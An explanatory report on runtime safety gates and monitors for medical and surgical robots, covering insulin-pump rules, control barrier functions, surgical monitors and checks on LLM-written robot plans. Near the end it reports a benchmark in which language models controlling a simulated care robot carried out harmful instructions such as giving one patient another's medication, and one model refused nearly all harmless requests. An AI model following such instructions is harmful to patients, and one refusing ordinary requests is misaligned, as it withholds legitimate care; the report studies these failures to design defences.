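STPA can also treat people as controllers, since they give commands too. Stefanakos and colleagues applied it to MammoBot, a two-armed prototype that supports patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray, when radiation prevents staff from holding them. The radiographer's unsafe actions included accepting a posture before it had settled and approving a movement without reviewing its safety margins. The patient might move unexpectedly or fail to report pain.

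The team used this list to write rules for the machine. The X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are motionless, the patient has assented and the radiographer has confirmed. After any interruption, the system must recheck the posture, planned path and patient's readiness. The team worked from a model of the procedure and expert opinion, and nobody has yet shown that the rules prevent harm in a clinic.

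### Turning a context table into a rule

Software can't test good advice such as "don't reduce insulin when glucose is high" until someone defines "high" and says what else matters. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) specifies these details for a device that connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a controller. The hazards are too much insulin and too little. The context is the glucose level, the amount of insulin still active in the body, and the direction each is moving. The controller can decrease, increase, stop or maintain the dose.

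The team went through the combinations of context and command and wrote 12 rules in a formal logic that software can check. The first is:

G[t₀, tₑ] ((BG > BGT ∧ BG′ > 0) ∧ (IOB′ < 0 ∧ IOB < β₁) ⇒ ¬u₁)

G means "at every moment" from the start time t₀ to the end time tₑ. BG is blood glucose, BGT is its target, IOB ("insulin on board") is the active insulin, and a prime marks a rate of change. If glucose is above target and rising, and active insulin is falling and below the threshold β₁, the controller must not issue u₁, the command to decrease insulin. Another rule requires the pump to stop when glucose drops below a threshold. A runtime monitor can apply such rules to every command without information about how the controller generated it.

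Medical knowledge determines the form of the rule, but the threshold has to come from data, and patients differ. When the team inserted the same kinds of fault into simulations of ten patients, hazards followed in 6.7% of runs for one patient and 92.4% for another. Thresholds learned from a group of patients missed between 21% and 28% of hazards in three others, whereas thresholds learned from each patient's own data missed at most 2%. The simulations covered about 12 hours without meals or exercise, so real patients would probably be harder to predict.

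The rules also depend on an accurate glucose reading. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies STPA to an insulin controller that learns by trial and reward, and identifies 17 unsafe control actions. In one of them, a sensor misguides the controller with inaccurate readings. The 12 rules could not catch this error because they use the same sensor. An STPA covers only what falls within the boundary its analysts set, and two careful teams can set different boundaries.

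### What makes an action high-consequence?

STPA produces a list of dangerous commands but doesn't rank them. Besides the severity of the possible harm, four properties should raise an action's rank.

The first is irreversibility. Zhou and colleagues divide a patient's possible states into safe ones, hazardous ones, and a region in between from which at least one available command leads back to safety. By this division, an action is hard to reverse if it leaves few such commands, or none. An insulin pump, for example, can't remove insulin it has delivered. In the simulations, the controller handled faults that reduced the dose better because it could make up the shortfall afterwards. After an overdose, the insulin kept lowering glucose even when the fault had gone. Bone is a simpler case, since a robot can't put back what it has removed. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted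 orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) adds that errors of a millimetre can be catastrophic in these specialties.

The time to harm matters as much, because a person can prevent the harm only if there is enough time to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it. In the insulin simulations, the hazard followed the fault by about three hours on average, which is enough for an alarm and a phone call. When Yasar and colleagues injected faults into their block-moving robot, the average time between a broken limit and the failure was 14.4 seconds for a dropped block and 1.7 seconds for a sudden jump. A surgeon who is already watching might prevent the drop but would struggle to stop the jump. The Therac-25 delivered its overdose in less than a second, so only an automatic gate could have prevented it.

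Vulnerable patients are less able to protect themselves from a robot's errors. Someone who is sedated can't report pain, and a patient who depends on MammoBot for support may be unable to pull away from it. Stefanakos and colleagues also point out that a screening patient would encounter the robot only once every three years, so designers can't assume she knows how it behaves.

Finally, some errors are hard to see. In earlier experiments on robotic spine surgery, Cho and colleagues had people judge how well a scan lined up with the patient's X-ray image. Participants could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not reliably enough to serve as a check. An automated method from another group failed in more than 6% of cases. Errors that are hard to see also leave less time for correction, because a surgeon can't begin to correct an error before noticing it. A slow harm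 that nobody can see may therefore need an automatic gate as much as a fast harm does.

### The same motion in a different step

All of these properties depend on a movement's context. Closing an instrument's jaws by a few millimetres is harmless in empty space, necessary on the right duct and disastrous on the wrong one, even though the motor command could be identical each time.

A fixed safety distance has the same problem. In *Run-time Monitoring for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Gogoladze, Alechina and colleagues considered a rule that the instrument must always stay at least a distance d from the aorta during removal of the oesophagus. If d is zero, the warning comes only when the instrument touches the aorta. If d is a centimetre, the warning will sound during safe and necessary work, because the surgeon has to remove lymph nodes close by. The team concluded that a good rule would also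 account for the phase of the operation and the instrument's speed and direction.

The quantity worth measuring can change with the task, and so can its limits. From recordings of practice surgery, Yasar and colleagues observed that needle angle was crucial in suturing, while force mattered in tying a knot, where too little leaves the knot loose and too much snaps the thread. In their block-moving task, the jaw angle had to stay below about 0.8 radians (46 degrees) while carrying the block and open beyond that to release it.

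Such rules depend on knowing which step is under way. The same team's software recognised the steps from the robot's movements alone, and its estimate of when a step began was off by an average of 76 video frames, or about two and a half seconds. During that time, a gate would apply the limits for the wrong step.

### High-alert medicines

Hospitals already classify drugs by how much harm an error could cause. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit organisation, publishes lists of high-alert medications, which carry a heightened risk of significant harm when used in error. Errors with these drugs are not necessarily more common than errors with other drugs. The list for acute hospitals includes insulin, opioids, anticoagulants (which prevent clotting), drugs that paralyse the muscles, and concentrated potassium chloride. Staff use the lists to decide where to add safeguards,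 such as restricted storage or an independent check by a second nurse.

The properties above explain many of the entries. Concentrated potassium chloride can stop the heart within minutes. A paralysed patient cannot breathe unaided or call for help, and an opioid overdose can look like sleep.

A list of drugs is easy to use but leaves out most of the context. Insulin is on the list because overdoses are dangerous, but a missed dose can also kill, and a check that makes insulin harder to give doesn't prevent missed doses. Some entries do specify a use. Methotrexate tablets, for example, are listed specifically for uses other than cancer, such as arthritis, for which patients take them once a week and can die if they take them daily by mistake.

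### Five actions of a bedside robot

The table illustrates these ideas with an imaginary robot on a hospital ward, and its judgements do not come from any study or standard. It sorts the actions by severity first, then by reversibility, then by the time available to intervene, whereas the FDA's risk scheme has two axes. The three scales are never multiplied together, so a low probability cannot offset a possible death.

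| Rank | Action | Severity if wrong | Can staff reverse it? | Time to intervene | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withdraw a line from a large vein | Death from bleeding or from air in the vein | No, the patient needs a new line | Seconds to minutes | Refuse unless a clinician at the bedside has identified the line and given the command |
| 2 | Change the rate of an opioid infusion | Death if breathing stops | Partly, with an antidote | Minutes | Hard limit on the dose, then a nurse's approval |
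| 3 | Reposition a patient | Fracture or a dislodged tube | Partly, with treatment | Seconds | Hold until posture, path and patient are ready and a nurse confirms; stop if force exceeds a limit |
| 4 | Hand over a tablet of medicine | Serious reaction to the wrong drug | Yes, until the patient swallows it | Minutes to hours | Automatic match of patient, drug and order; hold high-alert drugs for a nurse |
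| 5 | Fetch a blanket | Bruise from a collision | Usually heals by itself | Seconds | Automatic limits on speed and distance, with no approval |

A short time to intervene doesn't by itself mean that an action needs human approval. In the fetching task, a collision can happen in a second, but the likely injury is slight and the robot can brake faster than a nurse could press a button. Repositioning needs both human approval and an automatic force limit, because the nurse can judge beforehand whether the patient is ready, but only the force limit can act once the robot's arms are moving.

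The order would change with the circumstances. If the infusion were a slow saline drip, changing its rate would probably rank below repositioning. If the tablet were methotrexate, handing it over would rank higher. For a frail patient who could break a hip in a fall, even fetching the blanket would call for a wider safety distance. The gate therefore needs information about the drug, the line and the patient to set the level of strictness, and should apply the stricter treatment when any of it is missing.

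A strict gate can also create a hazard. Suppose the pump is delivering a drug to support a patient's collapsing blood pressure, and a request to raise the rate is waiting for a nurse who is busy in another room. The delay is an unsafe control action of the first kind, a command not given when needed. The designer has to rank the consequences of holding an action back as well as those of letting it through.

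## How can a robot's movement be checked in the instant before it happens?

The RAVEN II, the research robot from the hazard analysis above, sends new commands to its motors every millisecond. In that time the software has to read the joint positions, calculate the next command and, if there is a gate, test it. The simplest gates compare a number with a limit. Others calculate where the command would take the instrument, or apply different limits in different steps of the operation. Every gate has to act while the instrument still has room to stop.

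### Stopping distance

Suppose an instrument is moving towards a blood vessel at 20 mm/s. Measuring, calculating and signalling take 50 milliseconds in total, and the arm can slow down at 200 mm/s². The gate must act at a distance of at least

d = v·t + v²/(2a) + e

where v is the speed, t the delay, a the deceleration, and e the largest likely error in the measured distance between instrument and vessel. The instrument travels 20 × 0.05 = 1 mm before braking starts and 20²/(2 × 200) = 1 mm while braking. The gate must therefore act at least 2 mm from the vessel, plus the position error.

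| Speed | Travel during the delay | Travel while braking | Total before position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm/s | 0.5 mm | 0.25 mm | 0.75 mm |
| 20 mm/s | 1 mm | 1 mm | 2 mm |
| 40 mm/s | 2 mm | 4 mm | 6 mm |

A robot's total stopping distance is the distance it moves during the software delay plus its braking distance. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed from 20 to 40 mm/s triples the total. At 10 mm/s, the delay accounts for two-thirds of the total, so faster software would help more than stronger brakes.

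The formula assumes that the vessel stays still. An instrument moving at 20 mm/s takes 150 milliseconds to stop, including the delay, and a vessel moving towards it at 10 mm/s would close the gap by another 1.5 mm in that time.

### Fixed limits and virtual fixtures

The oldest checks are fixed limits on speed, force, motor current and workspace (the region the arm may enter). A speed limit shortens the stopping distance everywhere. A force limit restricts how hard the instrument can push, even when nobody knows exactly where the tissue is. These limits need little information and are easy to test, but each one has to suit the whole operation, and a force that is right for holding bone could tear bowel.

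A virtual fixture limits a robot's movement according to where its instrument is. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) describes two kinds that surgical robots can combine. A guidance fixture keeps the instrument on a path, and a forbidden-region fixture keeps it away from a sensitive organ. To guide an instrument, software can split the commanded velocity into a part along the path and a part away from it. The software passes on the first part and multiplies the second by a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the instrument cannot leave the path, and at 0.3 it moves off the path at 30% of the speed the surgeon asked for. At the edge of a forbidden region, the software removes only the part of the velocity that points inwards, so the instrument can still slide along the surface.

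The cavity boundary in the bone-milling example is a forbidden-region fixture. Its weakness is that a moving arm can't stop instantly when it reaches the boundary. A designer could move the boundary outwards by the stopping distance at top speed, but for the arm in the example, that would put a 6 mm margin around every vessel, even when the instrument is moving at only 5 mm/s.

### Control barrier functions

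A control barrier function avoids the fixed shell by tightening the speed limit as the instrument gets closer. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) begins with a function h that defines the region to keep safe. By the usual convention, h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the vessel, h could be the distance to the vessel wall minus a fixed margin. The gate allows a command if

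ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The symbols mean:

- x is the robot's current state, such as the position of the instrument.
- u is the proposed command.
- h(x) is how much room remains before the boundary.
- ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which that room would change if the robot carried out u. It is negative when the instrument is approaching the boundary.
- α is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. The designer chooses it to set how quickly the room may shrink.

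*Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) describes this as a limit on how fast safety may decay. On the boundary of the safe set, h is zero, so the right-hand side is zero and the gate rejects any command that would reduce h further. A robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it if its commands always satisfy the inequality. h qualifies as a control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one command that satisfies the condition. Otherwise the gate could have to reject every command, including the command to stop.

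The simplest choice for α is multiplication by a constant. With a constant of 10 per second and an instrument heading straight for the vessel, the inequality becomes v ≤ 10h. The instrument may move at 20 mm/s with 2 mm of room, at 10 mm/s with 1 mm and at 1 mm/s with 0.1 mm. Slowing down along this curve from 20 mm/s requires at most 200 mm/s² of braking, which is the most the arm in the example can deliver. A constant of 20 would let the instrument keep its speed for longer, but it would then need twice the braking the arm has.

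The basic inequality also leaves out delay. If each command is based on a measurement 50 milliseconds old, the instrument in this example crosses the boundary by a little under 0.1 mm. Designers can correct for this by predicting where the instrument will be when the command takes effect, or by widening the margin.

If a command fails the test, the gate doesn't have to stop the robot. It can look for the closest command that passes:

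minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here u₀ is the original command, from a surgeon or software, and u is the command sent to the motors. Like the insulin rules, this filter works with any controller.

Researchers have tried this on several surgical tasks. The endoscopy framework mentioned above applies a barrier function to velocity commands during the removal of early cancers from the lining of the gut. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) keeps a suturing robot inside an ellipsoid once it begins a stitch, so that it can't pull the needle violently enough to tear the tissue. The robot is first checked for situations unlike those in its training, and the ellipsoid limits the damage if that check fails. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) cites filters that limit contact forces in robotic surgery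 while staying close to the surgeon's input. Its own filter acts after software has blended the user's command with the machine's. This is the right place for it, since two safe commands can blend into an unsafe one.

In the suturing work, the mathematical guarantee holds only if the robot's velocity controller tracks the safe velocity, which it will not do if a cable has snapped. A single function must also describe everything the robot must avoid. *Control Barrier Corridors* calls this a known challenge for robots moving among obstacles with complicated shapes, and the inside of an abdomen is at least as cluttered. Newer formulations handle hundreds or thousands of constraints at once, according to the BarrierIK paper, but someone still has to supply the obstacles' shapes.

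Contact makes the shapes harder to define, because a surgical instrument has to touch some tissue and avoid the tissue beside it. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) tested a similar problem outside medicine, using a simulated robot that had to press one button on a panel. A filter that permitted contact with the whole target completed six of nine runs safely. The full version, which permitted contact only with the relevant part, completed all nine and never halted the robot. The lack of halts matters because a filter that often halts the robot can look safe merely by keeping it from doing much.

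### Predicting what a command will do

A barrier function for velocity commands assumes that the arm will move as commanded. A more detailed gate simulates the arm itself. About ten years ago Alemzadeh's group built such a predictor for the RAVEN II, to catch commands that would make the instrument jump. It works in four steps:

1. The gate intercepts each motor command and reads the current state of the arm.
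2. A model of the motors and the arm's first three joints, which do most to position the instrument, calculates the state one millisecond later.
3. The gate compares the predicted motor acceleration, motor velocity and joint velocity with thresholds. The team set these from 600 fault-free runs, near the top of the normal range.
4. If all three exceed their thresholds, the gate holds the arm in its last safe state or triggers an emergency stop.

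On surgeons' advice, the team defined a dangerous jump as a movement of more than 1 mm within one or two milliseconds. They tested the predictor in simulation against faults in the surgeon's input signal and in the motor commands, and compared it with the robot's existing checks.

| Where the fault lay | Simulated runs | Gate | Dangerous jumps detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's input signal | 1,925 | Predictive model | 89.8% | 12.4% |
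| | | Existing checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Motor commands | 1,361 | Predictive model | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| | | Existing checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |

The existing checks compared each command with a fixed threshold and often reacted only after the arm had jumped. The prediction took 0.011 milliseconds on average, about a hundredth of the control cycle, which left ample time to block the command.

False alarms are the main drawback. The last column gives the share of harmless runs in which the gate raised an alarm. The predictive gate's 12% is tolerable only if faults are common, as they were in the experiment. If one run in 1,000 contained a dangerous jump, this gate would raise about 120 false alarms for every real one.

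The gate also catches only movements fast enough to count as a jump. A movement of 1 mm in two milliseconds is a speed of 500 mm/s, far faster than instruments move in normal surgery. An instrument that slid smoothly into an artery at 20 mm/s would pass the test. Because the predictor protects only against lurches, a virtual fixture or barrier function has to prevent smooth movements to the wrong place.

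*Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (Zhang, Afroze and colleagues, 2026) examines false alarms more closely. Its monitor compares the robot's reported joint positions and motor torques over 227-millisecond windows, so it makes 15,850 decisions per hour of surgery. Even if it misjudged only one normal window in 1,000, it would raise about 16 false alarms an hour.

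The team added artificial errors to recordings of normal movement and tested how small an error the monitor could detect. The monitor ranked faulty windows above normal ones 90% of the time when a sudden shift at the instrument tip reached 0.14 mm. A gradual shift had to reach 1.3 mm, more than the 1 mm that the team takes as the largest clinically acceptable deviation. When the team fixed the number of false alarms in advance, it found no workable threshold for either kind of shift, because a few normal windows scored so high that any threshold above them also missed the faults. Good average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that surgeons could work with such a monitor.

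### Switching to a simpler controller

Filtering single commands is of limited use when the controller producing them has become unreliable altogether. Another design, called a simplex architecture, switches to a different controller. It combines a complex controller that does the work, a simple one that can do very little but that engineers can test thoroughly, and a switch between them. The complex controller might be software that learned to suture from recordings, while the simple one might only bring the arm to rest and hold it there.

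Deciding when to switch is the hard part, because the simple controller needs enough time and space to succeed. In the vessel example, if that controller can only brake, the last safe point to switch is 2 mm plus the position error from the vessel. Before each command, the switch must check whether the simple controller could still keep the patient safe if that command went ahead. This is a stricter test than checking whether the patient is safe now. The switch also needs a rule for returning control, or it could flip back and forth several times a second. The simplest rule is to require a person to confirm the return.

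The RAVEN II has a simple version of this. Alemzadeh and colleagues describe how its safety processor applies the brakes if the control software stops sending a regular signal that it is working, or reports that the surgeon's foot has left the pedal. The arms also can't begin to move until the user gives a start signal. In the group's fault tests, these mechanisms did much to prevent unintended movement. But brakes can only hold the arm still, and keeping a clamp shut on a bleeding vessel would require a simple controller.

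*Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) describes a gate for assistive robots that people with limited mobility would control through electrical signals from the brain. Software decodes each signal as one of four commands: grasp, release, move or rotate. The gate puts the robot into an idle state if the signal is noisy, if the decoded command is uncertain or keeps changing, or if the resulting action is unreachable, unsafe or out of sequence.

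The gate was tested on 5,184 recorded trials from nine people. The decoders chose the right command in only 27% to 46% of test trials, when guessing would have scored 25%. The gate correctly stopped or allowed the command 94% to 97% of the time, and took less than a millisecond. But it stopped the robot in 52% to 71% of trials. Most of those stops were correct, but a person trying to pick up a cup would still find the robot frustrating. In surgery, frequent stops would also lengthen the operation.

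### Monitors that follow the steps of an operation

None of the gates above depends on which step the surgeon is performing. Context-aware monitors are designed to use that information. Yasar and colleagues developed the idea in their 2019 block-moving study, where they set separate limits for each step.

The results depended heavily on how the limits were set. The team ran 20 trials with faults that could cause a sudden jump. The monitor flagged all ten trials that ended in failure, but also seven of the ten that ended harmlessly. When the team loosened the limits by one standard deviation, the monitor raised no false alarms but missed all ten failures. Dropped blocks were easier to detect, and the monitor caught all six with either setting. Loosening the limits reduced false alarms from two in ten harmless trials to one, but also shortened the average warning time by three seconds. A designer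 would have to tune each limit separately, because the best setting for one hazard was useless for another.

Yasar and Alemzadeh's 2020 system replaced the limits with neural networks, including a separate error detector for each gesture, such as pushing the needle through tissue. For suturing, they used 39 recordings made on a bench with a research version of the da Vinci. They watched the videos and marked 144 of the 793 gestures as faulty. For block-moving, they used 115 simulated runs, in which 890 of the 4,557 gestures were faulty.

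| | Suturing | Block-moving |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures recognised correctly | 84% | 95% |
| Accuracy (AUC) with the gesture known | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy (AUC) without it | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Average timing of the alarm | 57 ms late | 1,693 ms late |
| Faulty gestures detected early | 44% | 28% |

AUC is the chance that the monitor gives a faulty moment a higher score than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Knowing the gesture was clearly helpful, but the benefit was uneven. The detector's AUC was 0.93 for passing the needle between instruments and for pulling the thread, where the most common error was an instrument out of the camera's view. For positioning the needle, it was 0.50.

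The last two rows show that the 57 and 1,693 milliseconds are average delays after an error, not time left to react, as stated earlier. The paper's abstract calls them "reaction time windows", but its results give both figures a minus sign, which the paper defines as detection after the error has occurred. The timing also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about one second for suturing and more than five for block-moving. Some late alarms could still precede an injury, because an error such as a badly held needle doesn't hurt anyone immediately. But a gate has to act before the movement, and this system did so in fewer than half of the cases.

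Recognising the gesture caused part of the delay. A simpler monitor that skipped this stage gave its suturing alarms 221 milliseconds early on average, but it was less accurate. When the team supplied the correct gesture boundaries by hand, the context-aware monitor's alarms were also early, by 53 milliseconds. Faster recognition would therefore help, but a designer may still have to choose between an early alarm and a reliable one.

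### From the laboratory to an operating room in Utrecht

Newer work has reached live surgery by testing for much simpler events. A group in Utrecht writes rules for removing the oesophagus in the same kind of logic as the insulin rules above. Besides distance from the aorta, Gogoladze and colleagues list other requirements to monitor: instruments should not touch each other or leave the camera's view, the needle should pass through the layers in the right direction, and the surgeon should complete each phase before starting the next. They would also like to detect hesitant or hasty movements, but what is hasty for one surgeon may be normal for another.

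For a second paper, *Run-time verification of robot-assisted surgery using visual input*, Gogoladze, van Jaarsveld and colleagues asked 32 surgeons on a training course which warnings they would want. The average usefulness score was 4.4 out of 5. The most popular warning was for excessive force on tissue, chosen by 81%. Three others were each chosen by 75%: an active heat source too near a vital structure, irregular instrument movement, and a collision with a vital structure. The seven experts chose slightly more warnings on average than the 25 trainees, so the demand doesn't come only from beginners.

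The group could not test the most popular warning, because the da Vinci's manufacturer does not give researchers access to the robot's sensors. The only input was the surgeon's video, and software can't measure force directly from video. So the group chose the easiest rule, that all four instruments must stay in view, and ran the monitor for 15 minutes during a stomach cancer operation at University Medical Centre Utrecht. The surgeon saw no warnings.

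The software was fast enough to keep up with the video, taking at most 36 milliseconds to process each frame, with a new one arriving every 40. In 30 sampled frames, it found the hook every time the hook was present and falsely detected it twice, but six of its 16 detections of the suction tool were wrong. The team suspects this was partly because the software had learned from a different operation, on the oesophagus.

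*Monitoring da Vinci, Safety Managed by a Robot*, a thesis from Utrecht University, simulated the more dangerous case by recreating a real injury to the aorta from a surgical video. It found that a monitor would have warned the surgeon before the injury. That supports the rule, but a rule written with a known accident in mind is likely to catch that accident. A harder test would run the monitor on hundreds of uneventful operations and count the warnings.

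The Utrecht monitor has shown that software can keep up with live surgical video. It has not yet located an artery during an operation and warned anyone about it, and it cannot stop the robot.

### What if the boundary is in the wrong place?

Virtual fixtures and barrier functions enforce a boundary. The most serious objection to them is that soft tissue moves and changes shape during the operation, so it can cross that boundary. A barrier function could keep the instrument clear of where the artery was a minute ago, and its mathematical guarantee would still hold, because the guarantee covers only the model of the patient.

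Error in the distance to a boundary has three sources: the original registration of the scan to the patient, movement of the tissue since then, and the robot's measurement of its own position. Registration errors can involve rotation as well as a shift. A rotation of 1 degree moves a point 100 mm from the centre of rotation by 1.7 mm, so an alignment that looks good at the centre can be poor at the edge. In the button-pressing experiment, the filter tolerated a 30 mm shift in the layout, but a 5-degree rotation prevented the press. The researchers concluded that the filter needs new geometry whenever the layout changes. The layout of soft tissue changes constantly, so a filter used there would need constant updates.

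The position a robot reports for itself can also be wrong. When a RAVEN II worked under a 500-gram load for six hours, the reported angle of one joint drifted 0.8 degrees from an external sensor's reading, though nothing had broken. If the team's conversion for its other measurements applies to this joint, that is about 6 mm at the instrument tip, three times the stopping distance in the vessel example. The drift was far too slow for the monitor to detect in its short windows. Zhang and colleagues detected such discrepancies as small as 0.65 mm with a separate hourly check, which compared the reported position with the external sensor and with two motors that share a cable.

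Designers usually allow for known errors by enlarging the margin. *Control Barrier Corridors*, for example, adds together the robot's radius, the obstacle's radius and a safety tolerance. Suppose the errors in the vessel example are 1 mm for registration, 1 mm for tissue movement and 0.5 mm for the robot. In the worst case they add up to 2.5 mm. If they are random and independent, a designer can combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 1.5 mm. The smaller figure is often unsafe because a bad registration shifts every measurement in the same direction, so the error doesn't average out.

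A large margin can obstruct surgery, since surgeons often have to work close to vessels. The gate can reduce the margin by slowing the instrument. With a position error of 1.5 mm, an instrument moving at 20 mm/s must stay 3.5 mm from the vessel, but at 7 mm/s it can approach to within 2 mm. If the position error exceeds 2 mm, no speed makes that approach safe, and the gate must refuse it or leave the decision to the surgeon.

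Tracking the tissue and moving the boundary with it reduces the error but adds delay. At the Utrecht system's speed, a change that happens just after one frame could take 76 milliseconds to register (40 waiting for the next frame and 36 in processing). An instrument moving at 20 mm/s travels about 1.5 mm in that time. Blood or smoke can also hide the tissue. The gate should then widen the margin as the last good measurement gets older, and eventually hold the instrument still if the situation allows.

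These methods suit bone well, but the case for using them on soft tissue is much weaker. In the suturing work, the user defines the safe region, so the guarantee can't be better than that person's estimate of where the danger is. The live test in Utrecht located instruments rather than anatomy. Anyone relying on a boundary around an artery would first need measurements from living patients of how far the artery's tracked position is from its actual position, including during the worst moments of an operation.

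Until then, limits that do not depend on a map are worth keeping. A force limit still works after the tissue has moved, provided the robot can measure the force. It protects well against a blunt instrument pressing on an organ, but poorly against a blade or an electric current, which can cut with hardly any force.

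## How can a plan written by an AI model be checked before a robot carries it out?

A motor-level gate can stop a robot's arm before it hits a patient, but it doesn't check whether the tablet in the gripper is meant for that patient. This gap matters more now that researchers let AI models decide what a robot does next. A large language model can turn "bring Mr Khan his morning tablet" into a list of skills such as drive, pick up and hand over. The robot can then deliver the wrong drug even if every motion stays within its limits on speed, force and position.

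Vision-language-action models are even harder to check. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. One part of the model encodes camera images, a language model combines them with a written instruction, and a decoder turns the result into motor commands. Some of these models produce a sequence of future movements from a single image. Because the output contains no list of steps for a gate to inspect, another component has to state the plan in words or symbols before it can be checked. One solution is to have a language model choose each skill and a vision-language-action model perform it, with the gate between them.

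### Can the planner refuse unsafe requests itself?

Many language models already refuse some harmful requests, and a separate gate might be unnecessary if they did so reliably. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models by giving each one control of a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as one to give patient A the medication labelled for patient B.

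On average, 54.4% of the responses violated medical ethics. The rate for individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%, with a median of 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models whose weights are public. Newer models did better, so the latest ones may refuse more often. Extra training on medical material made no significant difference overall. Models refused plausible instructions, such as changing a device's settings or ignoring an alarm, less often than openly destructive ones.

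Reminding the models to behave responsibly helped only slightly. Among the 17 models with the highest rates, the average fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one small medical model refused 96.3% of harmless requests, up from 7.0%, which would make the robot useless.

The study measures how models respond to harmful requests, not how often they make mistakes with ordinary ones. But it shows that refusal varies too much between models to be relied on to stop unsafe plans. The model that decides whether to refuse also writes the plan, so whatever causes an error in the plan can also keep the model from detecting the danger.

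### Writing clinical rules in temporal logic

A separate gate that checks the plan needs rules that software can test. Many clinical rules concern order and timing, and these can be written in a formal language called temporal logic. Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards*, propose taking the rules from clinical pathways, documents that set out how staff should care for patients with a given condition. A pathway already contains target ranges, times, the order of actions, and links between events, such as taking a pill and its effect.

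Their example is a patient who takes two pills a day for high blood pressure. One rule is that whenever the patient takes a pill, the blood pressure must fall at some point between one and three hours later. In symbols:

G (pill ⇒ F[1 h, 3 h] pressure falls)

G means "at every moment" and ⇒ means "implies", as in the insulin rule. F[1 h, 3 h] means "at least once between one and three hours from now".

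This rule can't be a gate for the pill, because the answer may not be known for three hours. A runtime monitor could use it to tell a nurse that the drug isn't working or that the patient never swallowed it. A gate needs a rule that it can settle at the moment of the request:

G (release pill ⇒ fewer than two pills in the past 24 hours)

In the team's illustration of one day on the ward, the pill dispenser opens at 21:00 as scheduled and again at 21:02. The monitor flags the second opening and the robot locks the dispenser, but the extra pill is already out. If the dispenser had needed the monitor's approval before opening, the same count of openings would have kept the pill inside.

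Franchini and colleagues also separate writing the rules from enforcing them. Clinicians write the pathway, and software elsewhere translates it into rules that the robot can test but not change. The monitor reports how far a measurement breaks a rule, so a systolic pressure of 152 against a limit of 140 scores −12, and it gives a separate level of confidence. The paper argues for a design that the team has not deployed, and the day on the ward it describes is invented.

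Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, tested rules of the second kind, which a gate can settle at once, on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. One rule was that the gripper must not open while the robot is driving:

G (request to open gripper ⇒ ¬ driving)

The robot picked up a box and set off on a five-metre drive. After two metres, it received a request to open the gripper. It dropped the box when run without the gate, but with the gate it kept the gripper closed and drove on to its destination. In a separate benchmark with no robot, monitoring added roughly 5 to 17 milliseconds per action, which is negligible for fetching and carrying.

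Their work also shows that blocking an action's progress messages doesn't stop the action once a controller has accepted it. The gate has to send a cancellation and keep track of which actions are still running.

### Task safety contracts

Somebody still has to work out which rules apply to a new request. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, built a system called SafeGate that does this in six steps:

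1. A language model looks for hazards in the command itself, in the surroundings and in what it has been told about the user. For each, it considers physical, psychological and operational hazards, and any danger the finished task would leave behind. It also lists missing information.
2. The system matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance, with conditions for preventing it.
3. Fixed rules decide what happens. They reject a command with a severe hazard that nobody can prevent, hold it if critical information or a template is missing, and otherwise authorize it.
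4. For an authorized command, the system combines the templates' conditions into a task safety contract.
5. The planner writes a plan, and a verifier simulates it step by step against the contract. If repeated repairs fail, the system rejects the command.
6. A runtime monitor tests the contract again as the robot acts.

The contract has three kinds of condition. A guard must be true before a particular action, such as "the cup is closed" before the robot lifts a hot drink. An invariant must stay true throughout, such as "the robot is at least half a metre from anyone it isn't serving". An abort condition describes a danger that must never arise, such as a person stepping into the robot's path. The monitor tests guards and abort conditions before each action, then invariants and abort conditions after it.

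Any violation halts the robot. The monitor then rejects every later action, so the planner can't override the halt by proposing a different step. Stopping this way is suitable for a robot carrying a tablet, but not for one holding a patient up.

### Checking every route a plan allows

A verifier can only test the events it receives, and a plan written as a list of skills leaves out many of them. Suppose a ward robot must never enter an isolation room, and its plan is "go to bed 12". The plan passes because it doesn't mention the room, but the shortest route to bed 12 may go through it.

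*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding such hidden steps. It needs a map of connected places, a list of the routes the robot's navigation software may choose for each action, and the safety rules. The method expands each action into the places the robot would pass through and searches every permitted combination. It certifies the plan if no route breaks a rule, and otherwise returns a route that does as a counterexample. If the navigation software can be made to follow a particular route, the method also looks for the most efficient safe one.

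Checking every permitted route is stricter than checking only the expected one. In one of the team's cases, two routes were equally short, but only one was safe. The robot would normally have taken the safe route, but the method did not certify the plan because the software could have selected the other.

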